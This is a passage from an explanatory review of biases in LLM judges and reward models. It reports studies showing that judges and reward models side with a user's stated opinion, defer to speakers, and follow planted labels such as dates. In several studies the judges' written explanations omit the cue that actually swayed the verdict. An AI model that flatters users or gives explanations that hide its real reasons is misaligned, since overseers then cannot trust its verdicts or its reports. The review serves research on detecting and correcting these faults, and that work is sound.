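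GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets, which doesn't support Lee and colleagues' claim that the failure is a fundamental limitation that greater capacity doesn't remove. The random references are also so strange that a human marker might suspect a misprint, and a judge that silently followed them would be of little use to a school with an error in its answer key. The plausible references are closer to real cases, such as an outdated key, so GPT-4o's losses on them, between 8 and 22 points, are the better guide to what a user would have seen.

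### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Psychologists knew this kind of error in people long before LLMs. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Whether anything in it is actually true makes no difference. Here are two:

> All vehicles have wheels. All boats are vehicles. So all boats have wheels.

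> All flowers need water. All roses need water. So all roses are flowers.

The first argument is valid, although its conclusion is false. The second has a true conclusion but is invalid, because its premises could be true even if roses were trees. People tend to judge such arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, which Evans, Barston and Pollard called belief bias in 1983.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) labelled each syllogism for validity and for believability, and found that most of the models it tested did better when the two labels agreed. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Bertolazzi and colleagues had earlier given models a choice of plausible and implausible conclusions, and the models favored the plausible ones whether or not they followed from the premises.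 Other researchers have found the effect in propositional logic, which deals with words such as "if" and "or".

The objection from truth doesn't apply here, because an argument can be valid even if its conclusion is false. A judge that rejects the argument about boats is therefore mistaken. Essays are very different from syllogisms, but the same error, judging the conclusion instead of the argument for it, would explain why essay graders mark down conclusions they reject.

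People make the substitution with everyday arguments too. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes three experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann on disputed political claims, such as whether abortion should be legal in the United States. The researchers varied how well an argument's evidence supported its claim, and participants had trouble rating that support separately from their own opinions. The human raters in the bleach example may have found it easy to give two equal scores because a bare sentence has no argument to misjudge.

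### Questions without a known answer

A contested question such as the congestion charge has no answer key, so a judge's preference for one side can't be defended as accuracy. But an experimenter can't easily attribute the preference to the judge's beliefs either, because that side's argument may be better.

Comparing judges with opposite leanings is one way to separate a judge's leaning from the quality of the arguments. Suppose a judge that favors the charge gives the original argument an 8 and the opposite one a 5, while a judge that opposes the charge gives them a 6 and a 7. The original leads by 3 points with the first judge and trails by 1 with the second. If the two judges lean equally far in opposite directions, averaging these differences cancels the leanings. The original is then better by 1 point, and each judge's leaning shifted the difference by 2 points.

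This works only if judges with opposite leanings exist, and on many issues they may not. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked models for their positions on 107 issues from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website. Five models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, answered on every issue. Four others, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, answered on the ten where the first five disagreed most. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side in at least 95% of its answers before reading any arguments. On 21 issues, including school book bans and whether golf is a sport, the first five models nearly always agreed with each other. A panel of those models would agree about such an issue, and a developer could easily mistake their shared leaning for a fair assessment.

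These positions could be changed. The researchers gave the models human-written arguments that were all for one side, split evenly, or split three to one. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time after seeing only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after seeing only arguments against it. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) also found stances easy to steer in five open models, including gpt-oss-120b.

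Some of the movement looks less like a response to the balance of the arguments. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, in every trial when it had read only arguments against it. When it read one argument in favor and three against, its opposition fell to 6.7%. If the model already favored the law, one supporting argument may have been enough to restore that view. In a few cases, the arguments backfired. For example, one-sided arguments against a TikTok ban made Llama 3.1 8B's answers 12.2 points more favorable to the ban.

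Triedman and Shmatikov give each model an open-mindedness score from 0 to 100, based on how often and how far the arguments reversed its position. The scores on the full set were only between 5.2 and 7.1, although they conclude that models are open-minded on most issues. The scale explains part of this discrepancy. To score 100, a model would have to reverse its position even after reading only arguments that supported it. By their formula, a model that started fully on one side and then followed the majority of the arguments would score 33, and one that started nearer the middle would score less. The tested models scored well below 33, so on many issues the arguments cannot have changed which side they took.

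MillStone also measures whether a model changes its own position after reading an argument, which is different from how the model scores arguments. A model may change its position and still give low marks to arguments for positions it rejects. It is also unclear how much a model should change its position. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) considers hard legal questions, which have no correct answer to check a decision against, and argues that a decision-maker should be open to a compelling argument without being easily impressed. A model that agreed with every one-sided brief would fail that standard, as would one that never changed its position.

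### Judging a speaker instead of a statement

Attributing a position to a speaker can also change the verdict. *From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, November 2025) tested five small models on 790 factual questions in two ways. The model judged either whether an answer was correct or whether a speaker who gave that answer in a short dialogue was correct.

| Judge | True answer accepted: statement | True answer accepted: speaker | False answer rejected: statement | False answer rejected: speaker |
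|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2% | 75.1% | 80.3% | 67.3% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% | 75.4% | 90.4% | 78.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% | 37.0% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% | 25.7% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

The first three models agreed more readily with a speaker, whether or not the speaker was right. Applying the signal-detection formulas to GPT-4o mini's results shows that it accepted answers more readily (c fell from 0.30 to −0.11) but distinguished true answers from false ones about as well as before (d′ went from 1.11 to 1.13). Explanations had a similar effect on the image-reading judges that Cai and colleagues tested.

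Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, extended the comparison to other subjects and gave the shift a score:

$$\text{DDS} = \Delta_{\text{correct}} - \Delta_{\text{incorrect}}$$

Here Δ is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the question moves from the statement to the speaker, calculated separately for correct and incorrect speakers. If a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 75% on correct speakers and falls from 80% to 65% on incorrect ones, the score is 15 − (−15) = 30, although average accuracy stays at 70%. Lower accuracy on incorrect speakers means more agreement with them. The score is therefore the sum of the increases in agreement with correct and incorrect speakers, so a score of 30 means agreement rose by an average of 15 points across the two groups.

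In the version from January 2026, GPT-4o's score ranged from −53 on graduate-level science to +58 on personal conflicts from Reddit. The framing made it much more sceptical of speakers on the science questions and much more agreeable on the Reddit conflicts, but its overall score of −1.1 would suggest that the framing made no difference. The Reddit labels are shaky, because the researchers assumed that if the community sided with one person in a dispute, the other must have overreacted. That doesn't affect the score, which depends only on how often the model agrees.

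The size of the shift averaged 15.9 points, or about 8 points of agreement, across the five models in the published version. Whether the speaker was described as a person or an LLM changed the score by 17.7 points. Training one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to give consistent verdicts made it less deferential and raised its accuracy on speakers by 22 points, but attempts to correct deference often made models too sceptical.

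### The user's own position

The position that matters most to a model may be the user's. Models often tailor their answers to a user's views, a tendency known as sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether this affects feedback on arguments. They asked five assistants, all now old (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B), to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. They then repeated each request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to like the text, to dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it. GPT-4 compared the new feedback with the original.

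The feedback was more positive when users said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when they said they disliked it. The argument was the same each time, so its quality can't explain the change. But feedback could become warmer without the score rising, so asking for a score as well as comments would show how much of the change was politeness.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user gave it as a reply than when the models judged the same two answers side by side. A developer can apply this by showing the judge both texts at once, without saying who wrote or prefers either one.

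Leaving out only the user's opinion may not be enough, because a model can also infer it from other details about the user. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models news items based on 450 American policy dilemmas. Some prompts added a paragraph in which the user argued for one side, some added a description of the user's political group, and some added both. When a prompt described the group but included no argument, the model could adapt to the user only by guessing what such a person would think.

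Models that shifted a lot in response to an opinion did not necessarily shift in response to a group label, or vice versa, so a test of one cannot replace a test of the other. When prompts contained both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. Giving a model its own political persona changed its starting position but did little to reduce its shift toward the user. These results concern the models' own commentary, not their scoring of arguments. They also depend on three LLM judges that rated how far left or right each response was. For the combined prompts, the judges agreed only moderately on the shift (rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.76).

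Two studies test judges more directly. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton replaced one speaker's username with "Me" in records of online arguments, then had four models identify the attacker and assign blame. They concluded that sycophancy makes such verdicts worse. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026), judges could use tools to check an AI agent's work. Two judges examined the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had also received a false preliminary verdict attributed to an expert scored the migration 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99.

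## What judges' explanations and internal activations show

A developer who suspects that a judge relies on a verdict attributed to an expert, or on the user's identity, could read the judge's explanations. This takes much less effort than running paired edits, but it works only if the explanations mention whatever changed the verdicts. Some judges write that a claim lacks evidence and still score it high, so even an accurate explanation may not account for the score.

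### Labels that change verdicts without appearing in the reasons

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in September 2025. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a factual question, or the better of two short stories, and gave a brief reason. The prompt included invented labels that dated one text to 2025 and the other to 1950, and the researchers then swapped the labels. Other invented labels attributed the texts to a human, an expert, an LLM or an unknown source.

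The *verdict shift rate* is how much more often the judge chooses the first text with the labels one way round than with them swapped. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer in 72% of pairs when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and in 42% when the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 percentage points. The paper defines the rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but the figures it reports are these net differences, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out. The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of explanations that mention the label as a reason.

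| Favored label | Task | Shift, GPT-4o | Shift, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | Factual answers | 30 | 16 |
| 2025 over 1950 | Stories | 16 | 4 |
| Human over LLM | Factual answers | 4 | 6 |
| Human over LLM | Stories | 16 | 22 |

The judges' explanations never acknowledged the date in any condition, and gave reasons such as clarity and completeness instead. A faithful explanation has to mention the date only when it affected the verdict. The date decided at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 factual comparisons, so at least 30 explanations in each arrangement should have mentioned it. The smallest shifts in the table could be chance, since each comes from only 100 pairs.

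A judge might reasonably prefer a recent answer to a scientific question, in which case only the explanation is at fault. The reply format may also have contributed, because the prompt asked for the choice before the reason. An LLM writes its output in order, so the written reason could not have influenced the choice.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. On factual questions, two of the judges often mentioned the labels.

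| Judge | Label and task | Verdict shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date, factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date, factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | Date, factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Date, stories | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date, stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Education, stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Ethnicity, factual answers | −3 | 46% |

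The author's ethnicity appeared in almost half of Qwen3 235B's explanations of its factual verdicts, although ethnicity labels barely changed its choices overall. Its explanations of story verdicts almost never included the date, although the date changed many of those choices. A developer who searched the explanations for bias would therefore have wrongly flagged ethnicity as a bias and missed the effect of the date.

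### Explanations that change when the verdict doesn't

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) examined how labels affect judges' explanations. The five judges were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each judge compared two summaries of the same document. In most tests, one LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so neither deserved to win. The judges saw the summaries unlabelled, with one labelled as an LLM's work and the other as an older summarization program's, with those labels swapped, or with an uninformative badge.

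The paper reports that the judges largely rewrote their explanations when labels appeared, even when they kept the same verdict. The average change was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical explanations) to 1 (opposite ones). Those values are hard to believe because, by the published formula, they would mean that the explanations had largely opposite meanings, and because the same measure gave only 0.13 to 0.18 when the researchers changed a summary's length or confidence.

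The evidence that explanations follow the planted label is also weak. The researchers scored whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favored label or of the other one, with 0.5 meaning no leaning and higher scores meaning closer to the favored label. The average score was about 0.43 for Mistral 7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B, and at most 0.10 for the other three judges. On average, all five judges' explanations therefore leaned away from the favored label, though Mistral's did so only slightly. Comparing these scores with those for explanations written without labels would show whether the labels had any effect.

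The effect on verdicts was clearer. When the researchers revealed the true labels after a judge had decided under false ones, the judge changed its verdict 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries were the same. The study didn't include a condition that repeated the first labels, so some of these changes may have come from asking the judge again.

### Collecting evidence before choosing

Tapwal and colleagues propose a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting passages to support each note, but can't yet give a verdict. The protocol then locks the notes. The judge uses only these notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, and the totals decide the winner.

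The researchers compared this with asking for a direct verdict and with a simpler prompt that told the judge to evaluate the same four criteria before deciding. They also tested two edits, one that padded a summary and one that made it sound more confident.

| Result across the five judges | Direct verdict | Criteria in the prompt | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal summaries called a tie | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
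| Verdict changed after the true labels were revealed | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift toward the padded summary, in points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift toward the confident summary, in points | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |

The simpler prompt made the judges more responsive to padding and confidence than asking for a direct verdict did. The researchers suggest that confident wording raised scores on criteria such as fluency. A developer therefore can't assume that listing criteria will keep a judge's scores based on substance.

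Proof-Before-Preference looks much better, but a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect result in every row. These tests measure invariance, so the protocol also needs a sensitivity test, such as pairs in which one summary contains an error. The researchers acknowledge that the protocol produces more ties when summaries are nearly equivalent. They report no confidence intervals.

### Hidden states and directions

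Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can examine the computation behind a score as well as the explanation. An LLM processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that the later layers use. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The hidden state of the last token before the score feeds directly into the model's choice of score.

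Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. A judge reads an answer and its state is (2, 1). The experimenter adds a note that most reviewers disliked the answer, and the state becomes (2, 4). If the same note moves other answers' states in the same way, then (0, 1) is a direction that separates answers with the note from plain ones. Adding three times this direction to the plain state gives (2, 4), and subtracting it from the other state gives (2, 1) again. The experimenter can then let the remaining layers run and see whether the score changes, without editing the text. This is called *steering*:

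$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the original hidden state, v is the direction, α is the strength of the push, and h′ is the new state.

Xu, Li and colleagues used this method in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026). They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and had six models answer them. They then edited each answer with seven cues, each in a favorable and an unfavorable form. Seven judges, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, scored the results from 1 to 10. The researchers examined the hidden states of three smaller judges, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, and did most of this analysis on the Llama model.

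### How each cue changed the score

Llama 3.1 8B gave the plain answers an average of 5.84. The cues changed that average as follows:

| Cue | Unfavorable form | Change | Favorable form | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer opinion | Most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 | Most reviewers liked it | −0.46 |
| Author's identity | "A known extremist" | −0.94 | A group seen positively | −0.19 |
| Citations | "Citation needed" marks | −0.79 | Invented reference | +0.02 |
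| Length | Shortened | −0.60 | Slightly lengthened | +0.16 |
| Revision | Unreviewed AI output | −0.57 | Carefully revised | +0.77 |
| Source model | GPT-2 | −0.38 | GPT-4 | +0.01 |
| Tone | Negative, emotional wording | −0.07 | Neutral, scholarly wording | +0.17 |

The unfavorable cues lowered all seven judges' scores, by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Favorable cues had much less effect. Even a note that most reviewers liked the answer lowered Llama's score, so Llama may have been reacting partly to the presence of a review note and not just to the opinion in it.

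Tone had almost no effect on Llama's average score, but it had the largest effect of any cue in the rerun of CALM. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the judges in the rerun chose between two correct answers, where a small difference can decide the verdict. Most of those judges were also much newer than Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Llama's result is therefore weak evidence that tone doesn't matter to judges in general.

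Students who compared samples of the edited and plain answers rated them almost equal in quality for all six cues they checked, which didn't include source model. This supports treating the changes in score as errors, although a judge that can't check an answer might have some reason to consider other reviewers' opinions. The prompts printed in the paper contain the answer but not the question, while the method section describes both. If the judges saw only the answers, they had less basis for a score of their own.

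### What happens when researchers steer the score

Xu and colleagues found each cue's direction mainly from pairs in which the cue had changed the score by at least two points. They then added the direction to the hidden states of plain answers. They measured the effect as the average number of points the scores would have to move to turn one distribution of scores into the other. For comparison, they shifted the states by the same amount in random directions and in the directions of other cues.

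| Unfavorable cue | Shift from editing the text | Shift from the cue's direction | Shift from other cues' directions | Shift from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer opinion | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Each cue's own direction moved the scores 6 to 11 times as far as random directions did, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model. Other cues' directions had an intermediate effect, which suggests that the cues share part of their internal representation. A single direction is also a simplification, because for the five cues the researchers analyzed, it accounted for only 39% to 47% of the variation in how the hidden states moved. Five directions together accounted for 83% to 89%.

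Steering in reverse, by subtracting the direction, partly restored scores that a cue had lowered. On examples not used to find the direction, it closed 45% to 54% of the gap to the original scores, while having an LLM rewrite the text to remove the cue closed only 9% to 15%. About half the gap remained after steering, although the paper describes the steered scores as close to the originals.

These results show that changing the hidden state along this direction is enough to change the score, but not that the cue ordinarily changes the score this way. The experiment also used unusually large changes, the largest that still let the judge give valid scores and keep roughly the same ranking of answers. The resulting score shifts were about twice those from editing the text.

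Xu and colleagues make the same distinction and name path patching and causal tracing as ways to study the judge's ordinary processing. For example, researchers could run the judge on an answer with a bad-reviews note, replace one part of its internal state at a time with the matching part from a run without the note, and see which replacements remove the penalty.

The direction may also partly represent a low score, whatever the reason for it, because the researchers found it from answers whose scores had fallen sharply. A random direction is a weak control for this, since in a space of 4,096 dimensions it is unlikely to have much to do with scoring. A stronger control would use a direction found from answers that lost points for real mistakes. If subtracting the cue's direction also raised the scores of those answers, it would remove deserved penalties along with undeserved ones. The same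 question arises when researchers remove bias directions from reward models.

### Predicting which scores a cue will lower

Xu and colleagues also used the directions to predict whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. They measured how far each hidden state lay along the directions and trained a simple classifier on those measurements. They evaluated it with AUC, the probability that the classifier assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen answer that lost points than to one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

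The classifier scored 0.82 on three benchmarks not used in its training. On the full test set, it scored 0.85, while GPT-4o-mini, given only the text of the edited answer, scored 0.63. A more complex classifier did better than the first on the benchmarks used in training but scored only 0.75 on the other three.

The comparison with GPT-4o-mini favors the hidden-state classifier, which was trained on examples of this judge's mistakes, while GPT-4o-mini was given none. Four of the seven cues are short notes with nearly fixed wording, so a text classifier trained on the same examples could learn that bad reviews usually hurt an answer more than a mention of GPT-2 does, and might do almost as well. The hidden-state classifier was tested on new benchmarks but with cues it had seen in training, so the result doesn't show that it would detect a bias nobody had already tested for.

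### Whether written reasoning improves judges

Judges that write out their reasoning before a verdict are often more accurate. In September 2025, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with their thinking mode on and off. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. These are the 4B model's results on RewardBench:

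| Category | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking off, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |

Thinking helped most where the judge had something to check, but it took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. A rubric worked better than thinking for safety, where the correct verdict depends on a policy that the rubric can state. The smallest model stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety even with thinking.

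When the researchers added a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, thinking also raised the consistency of the 4B model's verdicts, from 86.6% to 91.8%. It raised consistency almost as much, from 89.2% to 93.8%, when they added an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter. The gap between the two narrowed only from 2.6 points to 2.0, so most of the improvement seems to come from steadier verdicts in general rather than greater resistance to majority opinion. The gains for position and length were larger, at 8 and 10 points.

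*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, suggests a narrower benefit from reasoning. It compared Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, but it made little difference to judgments about safety and knowledge and sometimes made them worse. In some of the failures, the judge's reasoning introduced irrelevant considerations. An argument about a congestion charge has no calculation to verify, so the gains in mathematics may not carry over to it.

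Stronger models may also depend less on writing out an explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that verdicts generally became less consistent when judges had to answer without explaining. On hard comparisons, however, DeepSeek V3 was as consistent without an explanation or slightly more so, while Qwen3 30B became much less consistent.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) gave judges the reasoning another model had written to reach its answer. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers when the reasoning was fluent. Strong judges made some use of the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that looked high-quality could still mislead them.

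Prompting a judge to reason doesn't reliably reduce its bias. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on the same unfavorable cues with and without asking for step-by-step reasoning. With an ordinary prompt, the cues lowered scores by an average of 0.86 points with reasoning and 0.75 without it. When the prompt told the judge to be strict, the losses were 0.35 and 0.36. GPT-4.1 is not a thinking model, so these results fit Lee and colleagues' evidence that training a judge to reason works better than prompting it to.

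## Reward models and what training on them produces

Reward models usually produce scores without explanations, so researchers compare the scores of different texts to find out what the models favor. Training on those scores can turn a slight preference in the reward model into a strong tendency in the trained model.

### Positions without arguments

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. Three open reward models (RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM), all trained on ordinary preference data, gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores. The gap was larger for larger models, but the models also differ in training data and methods, so size may not be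 the reason.

The researchers then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, and four datasets of facts and falsehoods. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model gave left-leaning statements a higher average score, and the lean usually grew with model size. The researchers had removed the few political examples they found in the data, so those can't explain the lean. They also tested whether false statements and right-leaning ones happened to share wording, by training a simple model that used only runs of three tokens. Its lean resembled Pythia's on just one of the four datasets.

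The lean varied by topic. Each number in the table is the sum of the study's estimate of the overall lean and its estimate for that topic. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Trained on ordinary preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
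| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

*The two columns come from different models, so their sizes are not comparable.*

Both groups of models scored right-leaning statements about taxes higher than left-leaning ones, although the lead of 0.13 is small enough to be chance. On climate change, a left-leaning statement may also agree better with the scientific evidence, in which case a reward model trained on facts should score it higher.

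These statements contain no reasons, so the experiment shows that the models prefer some positions to others, but it doesn't show that they ignore arguments. A left-leaning reward model could still score a good argument for a tax cut above a bad argument against it. The lean would matter most when two arguments were about equally good.

A left–right scale can also hide other patterns. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, October 2025) compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 Pew Research Center survey questions. Each reward model scored every answer option, and Elle converted the scores into shares. If "agree", "unsure" and "disagree" scored 2, 1 and 0, for example, their shares would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle then measured how closely these shares matched the answers of 60 demographic groups.

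The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they mostly matched the same groups best. The average rank correlation between their orderings of the groups was 0.67. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, which is hard to reconcile with a simple left lean. UltraRM and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model were in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the contrast.

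The conversion into shares may be part of the reason. A model that scored the three options 0.2, 0.1 and 0 would rank them in the same order as before, but the shares would be 37%, 33% and 30%. The model would then look most like whichever group was most divided, regardless of which answer that group preferred. Comparing each model's top-scoring option with each group's most common answer would avoid this problem.

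Elle also found that reward models sometimes favored stereotyped answers, though the stereotypes varied by model. Prompts intended to steer the scores toward a particular group's preferences did not remove these biases.

### Preferences from before preference training

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on. Zahraei and colleagues found that belief-driven scoring was already large in Tulu 3 before its preference training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (January 2026). They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

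Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", relatively higher, while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. One developer built a reward model on each base using the same preference data, and the top scores still differed: forms of "Love" for the Gemma version and forms of "Freedom" for the Llama version.

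To trace this difference to the base models, the researchers used the formula for what training on a reward model ideally produces:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_r is its probability after training. The reward is r, β sets how strongly training pursues it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Given any two language models, a researcher can also use the formula in reverse to calculate the reward that would turn one into the other. This reward depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Christian and colleagues gave less weight to tokens that both models would almost never produce. In all 21 comparisons between Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model was higher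 for "Freedom" than for "Love".

They also trained new reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on identical data. The gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In runs with more data, roughly 100,000 preference pairs brought the two models close together but did not close the gap between either of them and a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Two public reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

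One-word answers, like the political statements, give no reasons. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer answers showed similar patterns, but nobody has measured how much a preference for "Freedom" would change the score of an essay about a congestion charge. The experiments show that changing the base model may change which values the reward model favors, even with the same preference data.

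### Hedging, agreement and the removal of bias

Questions with known answers can show whether wording or a user's opinion outweighs correctness in a reward model's scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to test five reward models. Four were recent ones from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was OpenAssistant's older DeBERTa model.

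One test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A reward model could reasonably prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged one, since a hedge weakens a claim, but it should still prefer a hedged correct answer to a wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the direct one.

Another test added a suggestion from the user only to questions that the reward model had answered correctly without one.

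| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

This test sets stance against substance more directly than the political statements do, because one answer is correct and the user supports another. The Allen Institute's model sided with a mistaken user more than half the time. DeBERTa had answered every question correctly without help, but it chose the correct answer only 60.2% of the time when the user suggested it. The extra text seems to have both confused the model and drawn it toward the user's answer.

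Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases by changing the reward models' hidden states. To find a direction for hedging, they took the average hidden state for hedged answers and subtracted the average for direct ones. They then removed whatever part of each new hidden state lay along that direction:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Here h is the hidden state and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. In the earlier two-number example, a note about bad reviews moved an answer's state from (2, 1) to (2, 4). Removing the direction (0, 1) changes both states to (2, 0), so the note no longer has an effect. But if the second number also reflected real mistakes, the reward model would lose that information too.

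This correction worked fairly well for hedging, making all five models less averse to it. They still preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the correct answer first, and preferred hedged answers where they had been wrong, so the correction had not simply made them prefer hedging. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Removing the directions for length, position and hedging together lowered it only to 69.3%.

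The same correction can help one model and harm another. In a test with stated confidence levels, the researchers measured the correlation between the level a reward model preferred and whether the model knew the answer. Fully removing the direction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen3 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for its Llama model. The direction seems to have contained useful information about correctness in the Llama model.

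Agreement with users was harder to remove, because Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. The reward models represent agreeing with users and being correct in similar ways, possibly because the people in the training data were usually right, so agreeing with them was often correct.

Correcting a bias during training can create the opposite bias. DeBERTa favored long answers, but several of the newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalized long answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. The judges that Zhou and colleagues trained may similarly have learned to penalize style cues.

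### Correctness against style

The benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) varies both correctness and style. It includes three versions of each correct answer and each wrong answer: plain, longer, and longer with markdown formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains how the nine possible pairings of correct and wrong versions form three tests. In the easy test, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In the normal test, the styles match. In the hard test, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

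Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for correctness and 0.6 points for each step up in style. The correct answer would then lead by these amounts:

| Style of the correct answer | Wrong answer plain | Wrong answer longer | Wrong answer longer, with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
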